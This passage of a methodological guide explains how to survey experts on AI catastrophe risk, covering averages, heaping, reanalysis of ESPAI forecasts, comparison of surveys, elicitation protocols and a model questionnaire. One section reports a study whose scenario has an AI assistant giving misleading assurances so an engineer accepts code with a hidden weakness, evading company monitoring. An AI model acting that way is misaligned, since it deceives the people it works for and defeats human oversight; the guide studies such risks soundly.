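Neither change affects the median, because it depends only on the middle of the ranked answers. The median is suitable for describing the typical respondent, and using it requires no assumption about who is right.

If one of the five is right, and each is equally likely to be, the mean is the probability a reader should adopt. It is therefore the natural choice for calculating expected deaths when experts disagree. High answers account for most of it, with the 60 per cent answer alone contributing 12 of the 15.2 percentage points. Similarly, in ESPAI, the 47 per cent of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent on the general question contributed at least 10.9 of the mean's 16.2 points, so their own average was at least 23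 per cent.

The geometric mean of odds assumes that people's errors multiply the true odds by some factor and are as likely to make them too high as too low. It treats the difference between 0.1 and 0.001 per cent as real information. Adamczewski finds the method appealing in theory but advises using it only if the extreme answers are credible, since they may be overconfident.

Zeros are a more practical problem, because a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. At least one in twenty respondents gave that answer to ESPAI's general question. Suppose 5 people in 100 write zero and the other 95 have a geometric mean of 4 per cent. If the analyst replaces the zeros with 0.1 per cent, the result is 3.3 per cent. Replacing them with one in a million gives 2.4 per cent, and with one in a billion 1.7 per cent. Because the result depends so heavily on a value the analyst made up, the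 geometric mean is a poor choice for the headline of a large survey. It can work for a small panel if every member has given a considered, non-zero forecast.

When a question has several outcomes, the median probabilities may not add up to 100 per cent. Each respondent's probabilities for ESPAI's five long-run effects of HLMI did, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports medians of 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", which add up to only 75. The means were 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 per cent, which add up to 100. A chart that shows how probability is divided among outcomes should therefore use means.

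Counting respondents instead of averaging their answers leaves just as much choice about which result to emphasise. On the same question, Grace and colleagues report that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. A newspaper could lead with either figure. The two groups overlap, since 48 per cent of those who thought good outcomes more likely also gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent.

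### When answers bunch on round numbers

Most people answer with round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 or 50 per cent. This bunching, called heaping, can leave the median unchanged when opinions shift, or make it jump when almost nobody has changed their mind. The table shows three invented surveys of the same 100 people.

| Survey | Answer 1% | Answer 5% | Answer 10% | Median | Mean | Interpolated median |
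|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 40 | 5% | 5.80% | 6.0% |
| Second | 10 | 41 | 49 | 5% | 7.05% | 7.4% |
| Third | 10 | 39 | 51 | 10% | 7.15% | 7.6% |

Between the first and second surveys, 20 people raise their estimates from 1 to 5 per cent and 9 raise theirs from 5 to 10 per cent, but the median stays at 5 per cent. Between the second and third surveys, only two more people move from 5 to 10 per cent, and the median rises to 10 per cent.

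The interpolated median in the last column is a standard remedy. It treats an answer of 5 per cent as a belief between 3 and 7.5 per cent, the points halfway to the neighbouring round numbers, and spreads the people who gave that answer evenly over the range. In the first survey, 30 people are below the range and 30 are in it, so the fiftieth person is two-thirds of the way through it, at 6 per cent. The exact value depends on where the analyst puts the boundaries, but the trend is far smoother.

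ESPAI's answers followed the same pattern as the first pair of surveys, but in the opposite direction. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents giving at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. If about a dozen more of the 559 people who answered the question in 2022 had said 10 per cent instead of 5, the median that year would have been 10 per cent, and people would have read the 2023 result as a halving of researchers' concern.

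Heaping also affects confidence intervals. Analysts often calculate a median's confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the existing answers and seeing how much the median varies. Grace and colleagues quote bootstrapped 95 per cent intervals for the XPT's medians on extinction from AI, which run from 0.49 to 10 per cent for AI experts and from 0.10 to 0.75 per cent for superforecasters. The experts' upper limit is exactly 10, probably because several of the 29 experts gave that answer. Because the experts' interval is so wide, the eightfold difference between the two groups' medians is only a rough figure.

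### How an analyst's choices moved a date by 26 years

ESPAI's timing forecasts need much more processing than its probabilities of extinction. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then took the mean of the curves at each year. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data using more flexible curves and the median instead of the mean. He also combined the questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast.

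| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 for occupations comes from his rerun of the original method and differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

His 50 per cent date, 2073, is 26 years later than the widely quoted date for tasks, 2047. Both come from the 2023 survey, so the difference does not show that researchers have changed their minds. It arises partly because he also included the 774 answers about occupations, which came from other respondents. The gap is twice the 13 years by which the published forecast for tasks moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That change is still informative, because the organisers used the same method both times.

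The new curves contributed little to the difference. The original curves could match only two of a person's three points exactly, and some fitted the third very badly. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. These errors mostly disappeared in the average.

Switching from the mean to the median mattered far more, especially for late dates. When Adamczewski looked at the forecasts for occupations in 2080 and 2100, he found one large group of people near zero and another near 100 per cent, so a mean near the middle would describe almost nobody. The forecasts of people who expect full automation very late or never also keep the mean below 80 per cent for centuries, which is why the original method gives 2843. Once these people are a minority, how low their forecasts are doesn't affect the median.

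Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and only moderate confidence in combining the two questions, so his date is no better established than the original. Combining the questions stops writers from choosing whichever result suits their story, and he found that the press had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more widely. But the two questions produced dates decades apart, for reasons nobody fully understands, and a single date hides this serious inconsistency.

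Averaging years instead of probabilities would have been even worse. Among people asked when full automation of occupations would reach a 50 per cent chance, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years. The organisers had recorded "never" as 100 million years, so even fewer than one such answer in a hundred would produce that mean.

Adamczewski's most confident recommendation is to show how far respondents disagree. In his analysis, the middle half of experts' probabilities for full automation by 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. A single averaged curve mixes this disagreement with each person's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement and individual uncertainty each account for roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts.

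Analysts don't have to fit a curve to estimate a probability of catastrophe, so they have fewer ways to alter the result. They still choose which average to use, how to treat zeros, and whom to exclude. ESPAI's organisers publish the anonymous answers, which made this reanalysis possible, and other organisers who want their survey quoted should do the same.

### The surveys side by side

Several surveys have appeared since ESPAI's 2023 wave. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and said in its FAQ that the results would come soon. It has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which is probably the 2024 survey, since none of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves had that number of respondents. That report is the place to check before describing the 2023 figures as the latest. The table below covers the three earlier waves.

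In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to publication, the median was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and the middle half of answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent. The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One excluded any future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human no longer existed.

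The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the field. A critic objected that they had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, so the poll amplified views that were already prominent. The organisers accepted that the group was selected for its focus on existential risk but thought the critic overstated the effect of the reading material they had circulated. Either way, the median reflects the views of a group most of whom had already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to.

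The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of current and former American national security officials and other specialists. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, gives the number of respondents as 111. Forty per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. The median was therefore below 5 per cent, even though the XPT's death threshold for a catastrophe is about 80 times as high.

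| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Event | Condition | Deadline | Answer form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 21% | "Extremely bad" outcome | HLMI exists | None | 100% split over five outcomes | Median 5% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 559 of 738 AI researchers | 17% | Same | HLMI exists | None | Same | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,704 of 2,778 AI researchers | 15% | Same | HLMI exists | None | Same | Median 5%, mean 9% |
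| Zhang and co-authors, 2019 | 524 AI researchers | 20% | Same | HLMI exists | None | Same | Median 2% |
| ESPAI general question, 2022 | 149 of the 738 | 17% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | None | Open percentage | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| ESPAI general question, 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 | 15% | Same | None | None | Open percentage | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 language-AI researchers | 5% | AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | None | This century | Agree or disagree that it is plausible | 36% agree |
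| XPT, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Recruited panel | Extinction from AI | None | 2100 | Percentage | Median 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | 15 general existential-risk experts | Recruited panel | Same | None | 2100 | Percentage | Median 4.75% |
| XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Recruited panel | Same | None | 2100 | Percentage | Median 0.38% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Panel's experts | Recruited panel | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2100 | Percentage | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
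| Summit, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Not stated | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | None | 2100 | Percentage | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a lecture | 49% of the audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Companies largely unimpeded | None | Seven ranges | Median 40–60% |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | 111 national security specialists | Not stated | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | None | 2050 | Not stated | 40% give at least 5% |

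The results run from 0.38 to about 50 per cent, but few pairs of rows can be compared to find out why. The three ESPAI waves share a question, and the 2022 wave and Zhang and co-authors' survey also drew on the same two conferences. The XPT's groups answered the same question in the same months, so their results differ because the people differed. LEAP's two figures come from one panel. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, which shows that experts regard the speed of AI progress as important.

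Most other pairs differ in at least three columns. The summit's 25 per cent and ESPAI's 5 per cent, for example, come from different people and cover different deadlines and causes. The summit's deadline should lower its figure, while its inclusion of other causes should raise it. Selection is the most likely reason for the gap, since nearly all the attendees work on existential risk, but we can't prove this from the table.

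A survey reported on 7 November 2026 is left out here because its reported result is not a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could want a slowdown because they put the probability of extinction at 30 per cent, because they think even 0.5 per cent is too high, or because they worry about jobs. Comparing this result with ESPAI's would require the organisers' own account of whom they invited, how many replied and how they worded the question.

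### Why a lecture audience answered 50 per cent

Kestin and Soares adapted ESPAI's general question for a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 and got a median roughly ten times ESPAI's. Readers may want to know how much of the difference comes from each change.

The first difference was the people surveyed. They had come to hear Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and only 9 per cent were faculty or academic researchers. The published results include only those who completed the survey both before and after the talk. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 answered beforehand and 89 answered both times.

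Kestin and Soares also used a different form. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they offered seven ranges instead of an open box. The middle range was 40–60 per cent, labelled "roughly a coin flip", which is an easy choice for someone with no idea. The lowest was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible", which might put off someone who regards 3 per cent as a serious danger. A researcher who believes exactly 5 per cent would have to tick "5–20%", which Kestin and Soares code as 12.5 per cent. Their form would therefore have raised ESPAI's median from 5 to 12.5 per cent even if respondents' beliefs were the same.

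Finally, more than two years of rapid progress in AI separated the surveys.

Moving from 5 to 50 per cent raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, a factor of 19. Any four effects that multiply to 19 would fit the results equally well. Here are three invented examples.

| Account | Different people | "Unimpeded" | Ranges | Later date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 19 |
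| C | 9.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 19 |

In account A, the audience was far more worried than AI researchers. In account B, it was only somewhat more worried, and the form and the date accounted for the rest of the difference. In account C, the ranges lowered the answers. Four changes that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and the two surveys cover one each.

Even if we knew the size of each effect, the number of percentage points we attributed to it would depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose only two things mattered, with the different people multiplying the odds by 4.75 and the "unimpeded" clause multiplying them by 4. If we change the people first, the probability rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and the clause then adds 30 points, bringing it to 50 per cent. If we change the clause first, it adds only 12 points and the people add 33.

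Kestin and Soares do not try to divide the gap in this way. They list the differences and say that self-selection and the other differences probably account for the gap together. A repeat of the event could measure how much of the gap is due to the form of the question by giving a random half of the audience ESPAI's exact question. With about 65 people in each half, and answers that typically differ from the average by 30 points, the comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points, but would probably miss a much smaller one.

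The survey is more informative about how answers changed during the evening, because people filled in the same form before and after. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer raised it. The talk probably caused most of that change, although people who have just heard an hour of discussion may also feel that they are expected to give a higher answer.

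### Writing up the result

A usable report states who answered, what event they judged, by when, under what assumptions, and which average the figure is. For ESPAI's general question it might read:

In October 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question had no deadline. The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was about 16 per cent. Of the respondents, 47 per cent gave at least 10 per cent. The survey's response rate was 15 per cent.

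The first number is 1,321 and not 2,778 because fewer than half of the respondents saw this version of the question. The mean is given as "about 16" because 16.2 suggests too much precision. Individual answers differed from the mean by about 25 points, so chance in who replied could easily move the mean by a point in either direction. The wording and non-response could also bias it.

An accurate one-line summary is "At least half of AI researchers surveyed see a 5% or greater risk of AI ending or disempowering humanity." Replacing "ending or disempowering" with "killing" would make it false.

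Besides choosing the main statistic in advance, organisers should publish a chart of the full distribution, with the number of people at each round figure. This shows readers the heaping, zeros and separate camps that an average would hide. When a result combines two answers, organisers should calculate it for each respondent before averaging. For example, to find AI's share of the catastrophic risk that experts forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the ratio for each LEAP panellist and then took the median, which was 67 per cent for rapid AI progress. Dividing the median AI risk by the median total risk gives the same figure here, but the two methods can give different results.

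A report that uses the word "catastrophe" should always state the threshold of harm it means. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. "Experts say AI disaster more likely than not" would be a defensible headline for that result, but many readers would think it meant the end of humanity.

The Improve the News headline "Survey: 36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe" misreports a result from Michael and colleagues' survey. The item asked specialists in one branch of AI whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not whether they feared it. A better headline would be "More than a third of language-AI researchers in survey call a nuclear-scale AI catastrophe plausible".

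The other is Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. It reports the University College London survey, in which about 3 per cent of people named existential risk when asked for their main worry. The article gives the question as "What worries you most about AI?", omitting the words "one thing", which had limited people to a single worry. An accurate title would be "Few AI researchers name existential risk as their biggest worry about AI".

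## A step-by-step elicitation protocol

Engineers, doctors and environmental managers were collecting expert estimates long before anyone surveyed AI researchers about catastrophe, and they developed formal procedures for it. The best known are Cooke's classical model, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the IDEA protocol and the Delphi method. They are usually used to get a good estimate of an unknown quantity. A survey on AI catastrophe is meant to find out what individual experts believe, so its designer can borrow parts of these procedures but can't adopt any of them whole.

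### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of giving more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well. The experts answer the questions of real interest and also test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis.

Suppose an expert gives a median and quartiles for ten unknown quantities. These three numbers divide the possible values of each quantity into four bands, and about a quarter of the true values should fall in each band. If the bands contain 1, 2, 2 and 5, a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 35 per cent of the time, so the calibration score is 0.35. If they contain 0, 0, 1 and 9, the score is about 0.0001. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, gives no weight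 to anyone below a cut-off, and scales the remaining weights so they add up to 1.

Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 applications of the classical model made between 2006 and March 2015 in *Expert elicitation*. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Their paper *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies.

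That result overstates the model's performance, because the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to earlier comparisons, and adds that analysts also judged the competing methods by the formula that sets Cooke's weights. In a fairer test, analysts set the weights using some of the test questions and score them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen less than once in a thousand trials if the two methods were equally good.

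This is strong evidence for the model where good test questions exist. According to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, test questions should be closely related to the question of interest. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* adds that, ideally, their answers are unknown when the experts respond but become known later. Questions about next year's AI models meet the second requirement, but nobody has shown that they are closely related to the question of AI catastrophe, and short-run accuracy in the XPT did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. Organisers therefore have no basis for using Cooke's weights to combine probabilities of AI catastrophe.

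### SHELF

SHELF combines experts' judgments through discussion instead of weights. A facilitator trains a small group of experts in probability, and the experts disclose their interests and the evidence they are using. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves. After discussing them, the group agrees on one curve, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

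Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared the two methods while planning a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten questions with known answers.

| Measure | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Equal weights | Cooke's model | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
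| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 | 34.9 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on two of the three measures. But the experts had already answered the same questions alone, so part of its advantage may come from considering them a second time. The study had only three people and ten questions, so the ranking of the methods could easily change in another study.

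The weights were fragile too. Cooke's model gave Expert 1 no weight and split the weight almost equally between the other two. Expert 1's answers had differed most on four questions that asked for a number out of 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those questions, Expert 1 would have received the largest weight, 0.45. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, so ten questions provide little evidence of who is well calibrated.

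SHELF needs no test questions, so a panel could use it to discuss AI catastrophe. Its final curve would describe what the panel thinks an impartial observer should believe. If one member puts the probability at 0.1 per cent and another at 30 per cent, the agreed curve would not show the disagreement that a survey is supposed to measure.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the questions and answer privately, see the group's anonymous answers, discuss them, and answer privately again. An analyst then averages the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree.

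For each quantity, participants give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. The analyst converts the ranges to a common level of confidence to make them comparable. If someone is 60 per cent confident that a value lies between 6 and 14, with a best guess of 10, the 80 per cent range runs from about 4.7 to 15.3. Participants can change the new range if it doesn't reflect what they think.

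Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which they could later score. They invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 the second. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80 per cent ranges typically contained the truth 69 per cent of the time in the first round and 77 per cent in the second.

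Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish but meant 0.6, and two questions were ambiguous. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so Hemming and colleagues accept that asking participants to look at their answers again may have been enough to improve them.

Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 combined, so a small panel may be enough for a good estimate. This doesn't mean that nine people can represent the opinions of a whole field.

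The reef study took five weeks and needed only email, forms and a conference call. A fuller version takes more work. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes an IDEA exercise on an oyster parasite with 18 experts, 15 test questions and a two-day workshop. Two specialists helped write the test questions, so they could not take part. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, also call Cooke's method "fairly demanding".

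*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has also helped people predict which research findings will replicate. Those predictions can be checked too, so all of the evidence for IDEA's accuracy comes from questions whose answers can eventually be known. For AI catastrophe, the nearest comparisons are the XPT and its follow-up, where most of the disagreement remained after months of discussion.

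### Delphi and the 272-expert study

Delphi is an older method similar to IDEA. Experts answer questionnaires over several rounds, and between rounds they see anonymous summaries of one another's answers and reasons. They don't have to meet, so a Delphi study can include hundreds of people.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three. Participants considered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to dangerous AI capabilities, but estimated severity only for those they knew about. For each of those risks, they divided 100 per cent among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

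The experts estimated the probabilities under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they made sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The mean probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent in the first scenario and about 12 per cent in the second. For 18 of the 24 risks, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent under business as usual, and for five of those it stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations.

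These figures are far higher than the XPT's, largely because they cover much milder events. An event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The XPT's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Someone who expects AI to make a very expensive cyberattack possible could therefore give a high probability here and a tiny one in the XPT.

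The form may also have raised the answers, since splitting the probability equally over five levels gives each level 20 per cent. If participants gave that equal split a weight of 10 per cent, it would add 2 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe for every risk. That could affect the study's finding that no risk fell below 5 per cent even with mitigations, but it would explain little of the 21.5 per cent.

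Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the risks, which overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The survey did not ask participants for the chance of any such catastrophe. That one question would have shown whether their overall estimate was close to what their separate answers seem to imply.

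The study has other limits, most of which its organisers state. Participants could nominate themselves, and they judged the risks in their own specialities, which may be the ones that worry them most. The mitigation scenario was deliberately brief, so participants may have imagined different policies. Everyone received feedback between rounds, so we can't tell whether it improved the answers. The study is good evidence about which AI risks a group of risk specialists takes most seriously, but much weaker evidence about the probability of each.

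### Writing and testing the questions

The following protocol for a large survey of individual beliefs takes ideas from all of these methods and from earlier surveys on AI. A small panel could add IDEA's discussion and second estimate, as long as the organisers keep the first answers.

**1. Defining the construct.** Before drafting any questions, the designer should write one paragraph stating whose beliefs the survey will measure, about which event, by what date and on what assumptions. The paragraph should also list related things the survey will not measure, such as worry about AI or support for regulation. Five outside readers can then test the definition by judging whether short descriptions of possible futures fit it.

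**2. Draft the questions.** This takes longer than many people expect. When van der Gaag and colleagues collected probabilities from two cancer specialists, they spent about ten hours preparing the text for each two-hour interview. At this stage the designer should also choose the main statistic and write the sentence that will report it.

**3. Interview people as they answer.** Test respondents should resemble the people the survey is for. Each reads the questions aloud and says whatever comes to mind while answering. Afterwards, the interviewer asks neutral questions, such as "What time span did you have in mind?" and "Can you describe a future that would only just count?"

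If a quarter of respondents would misread a question, six interviews have an 82 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only a tenth would misread it, the chance is 47 per cent with six interviews and 72 per cent with twelve. Twelve is a reasonable number, split into two rounds of six so that the second round can test the changes made after the first.

The Delphi study shows why a second round is worthwhile. Six experts tried out its questions while thinking aloud and objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophic financial loss, since some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. The organisers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to no level. They knew about the gap but decided that another level would make the form too hard to use.

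**4. Run a pilot.** A pilot tests the whole survey on a small sample, under the same conditions as the real one. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) went through three designs in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*. They wanted experts to estimate the risk that AI systems would persuade people, mainly inside AI companies, to make decisions that weaken human control of AI. In one scenario, an engineer accepts code with a hidden weakness because an AI assistant gives misleading assurances about it.

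Their first questionnaire asked about every variable in their model of the risk. Participants found it slow and had trouble reasoning in such detail. The second asked for a single judgment of each scenario, so people had to consider at once how often such decisions arise, how effective the persuasion would be and how much damage would follow. That was too much to keep in mind, and the answers didn't show which factor had mattered. The third asked four questions about each scenario, one on its realism and one on each of the three factors, and nobody complained about the level of detail.

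The final version still had faults. Eight experts gave usable answers, but they disagreed widely about how much persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision. For the engineer scenario, one expert estimated an increase of less than 5 percentage points, and several estimated more than 30. Their written reasons suggest that they were partly answering different questions. The expert who gave the low estimate assumed that the company's monitoring would catch the bad code, while at least one who gave a high estimate assumed that the code had reached the engineer. Levy and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions in future and letting participants discuss them.

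Piloting can make a questionnaire easier to answer, but nobody can check whether it makes the answers more accurate, because the true risks are unknown.

A pilot for a large survey needs about 60 people, who should not take part in the main survey. The organisers should check how long each question takes, how many people skip it and whether any answers are impossible. According to AI Impacts, in ESPAI's 2023 wave an average of 96 per cent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90 per cent answered the most-skipped one, so a question that ten of the 60 pilot respondents skip probably needs rewriting.

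### Randomising versions

**5. Give random groups different versions.** The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference that the designer wants to be able to detect. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 47 per cent of people gave at least 10 per cent on the general question, compared with 41 per cent on the version limited to 100 years. To detect a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

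*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 41 and 47 per cent, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2419 + 0.2491) / 0.06² ≈ 1,070

Two versions therefore need about 2,140 respondents in total. At ESPAI's response rate of 15 per cent, the organisers would have to invite about 14,300 people, and paying each respondent $50 would cost $107,000. Detecting a larger or smaller difference would require a very different number of respondents.

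| Shares to tell apart | People per version | Invitations for two versions at a 15% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 37% and 47% | 380 | 5,000 |
| 41% and 47% | 1,070 | 14,300 |
| 44% and 47% | 4,320 | 57,500 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. ESPAI had 1,321 people on one of these versions and 655 on the other, so it had about a 72 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point difference. A survey of that size can test one change to a question well, but not five. If a designer compares three new versions with the original and wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm, each group needs about 1,430 people.

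The computer should assign the versions, and the organisers should record which version each person saw and in what order. When the organisers calculate completion rates, they should count people who leave after seeing a version as part of that version's group. If one version drives more people away, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

### Ranges, reasons and revisions

**6. Ask for a range and a reason.** After giving a best estimate, respondents can state the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable, since many probably have only a rough belief. Unlike a range for a count of starfish in IDEA, this range can't be checked later, because nobody will ever observe whether the probability of AI catastrophe was between 1 and 10 per cent. Ranges can still show that two people who both answered 5 per cent hold very different beliefs, if one gives a range of 4 to 6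 and the other 0.1 to 40.

Each important estimate needs its own box where respondents can explain it. Levy and colleagues provided one box for all four questions about a scenario, and often couldn't tell which answer a comment explained. A large survey can ask only a random third of respondents for reasons, which still yields plenty of explanations and saves the others time.

**7. Show experts where their own answers conflict.** Williams and colleagues built two checks to help their specialists spot conflicts. One calculated a quantity implied by each specialist's answers but not asked about directly, and suggested which answers to change if that quantity looked wrong. The other drew a hundred imaginary patients, coloured by the test results the answers implied. Williams and colleagues don't report how much the checks changed the estimates.

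A survey on AI can check a respondent's conditional answers against their direct one in the same way. If they conflict, the survey should show a message that doesn't suggest which answer is wrong and lets the respondent leave them all unchanged. The message should appear only when the gap is too large to be rounding, for example when the odds differ by more than a factor of two. Otherwise it would interrupt people whose direct answer is 5 per cent and whose conditional answers imply 5.4 per cent.

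### Repeating and publishing

**8. Ask some people again.** About six weeks after the survey, the organisers should send the main question to a random subset of respondents, without reminding them of their first answer. People are more likely to remember that answer after a shorter gap, but a longer one gives them more time to change their minds for good reasons. Six weeks is a guess, since nobody has compared different gaps for this question.

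With 200 replies, the share of people whose odds stayed within a factor of two would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The organisers should report this share as well as the two medians, because upward and downward changes can cancel out in a median. They should also ask respondents whether anything has changed their minds since the first survey, because a change prompted by something like a major AI accident doesn't show that the question is unreliable.

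**9. Publish the instrument and the data.** This includes every version of every question, the order of the pages, the invitation, the rules for excluding people and the changes made after the pilot. Levy and colleagues published their questions, anonymous data and code. Saeri and colleagues published their data and described many of their design decisions. They defined consensus on the vulnerability and responsibility ratings partly by the share of answers falling on the median, but the threshold is more than 60 per cent in the methods section and more than 50 per cent in the supplement. Readers can use the data to check how much the difference matters.

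Anonymous data can still identify people. A reader may be able to guess who the only senior woman from a particular company is, so the organisers should merge small categories before publishing the data.

### A model questionnaire

This short questionnaire uses the definitions and the percentage scale recommended in earlier sections. It should take about ten minutes.

*Instructions.* Please give your own beliefs. You do not need to be certain or to look anything up. Take into account whatever you expect governments, companies and other people to do, including in response to accidents. You may use as many decimal places as you like.

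*Definition.* An "AI catastrophe" means that one of these statements is true on 31 December 2100:

- **Extinction:** Fewer than 5,000 humans are alive.
- **Collapse:** At least 5,000 but fewer than 1 million humans are alive, and the population has been below 1 million for the past ten years.
- **Disempowerment:** At least 1 million humans are alive. For the past ten years, AI systems have controlled the armed forces and police of states that contain most of the world's people, and no human institution has been able to overrule them or switch them off. This counts even if people agreed to the arrangement at the start.

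The outcome counts only if the actions of AI systems, or people's use of AI, did more than anything else to bring it about. People who freely chose to continue in digital form count as living humans.

1. What is the probability that an AI catastrophe will happen? ___ per cent
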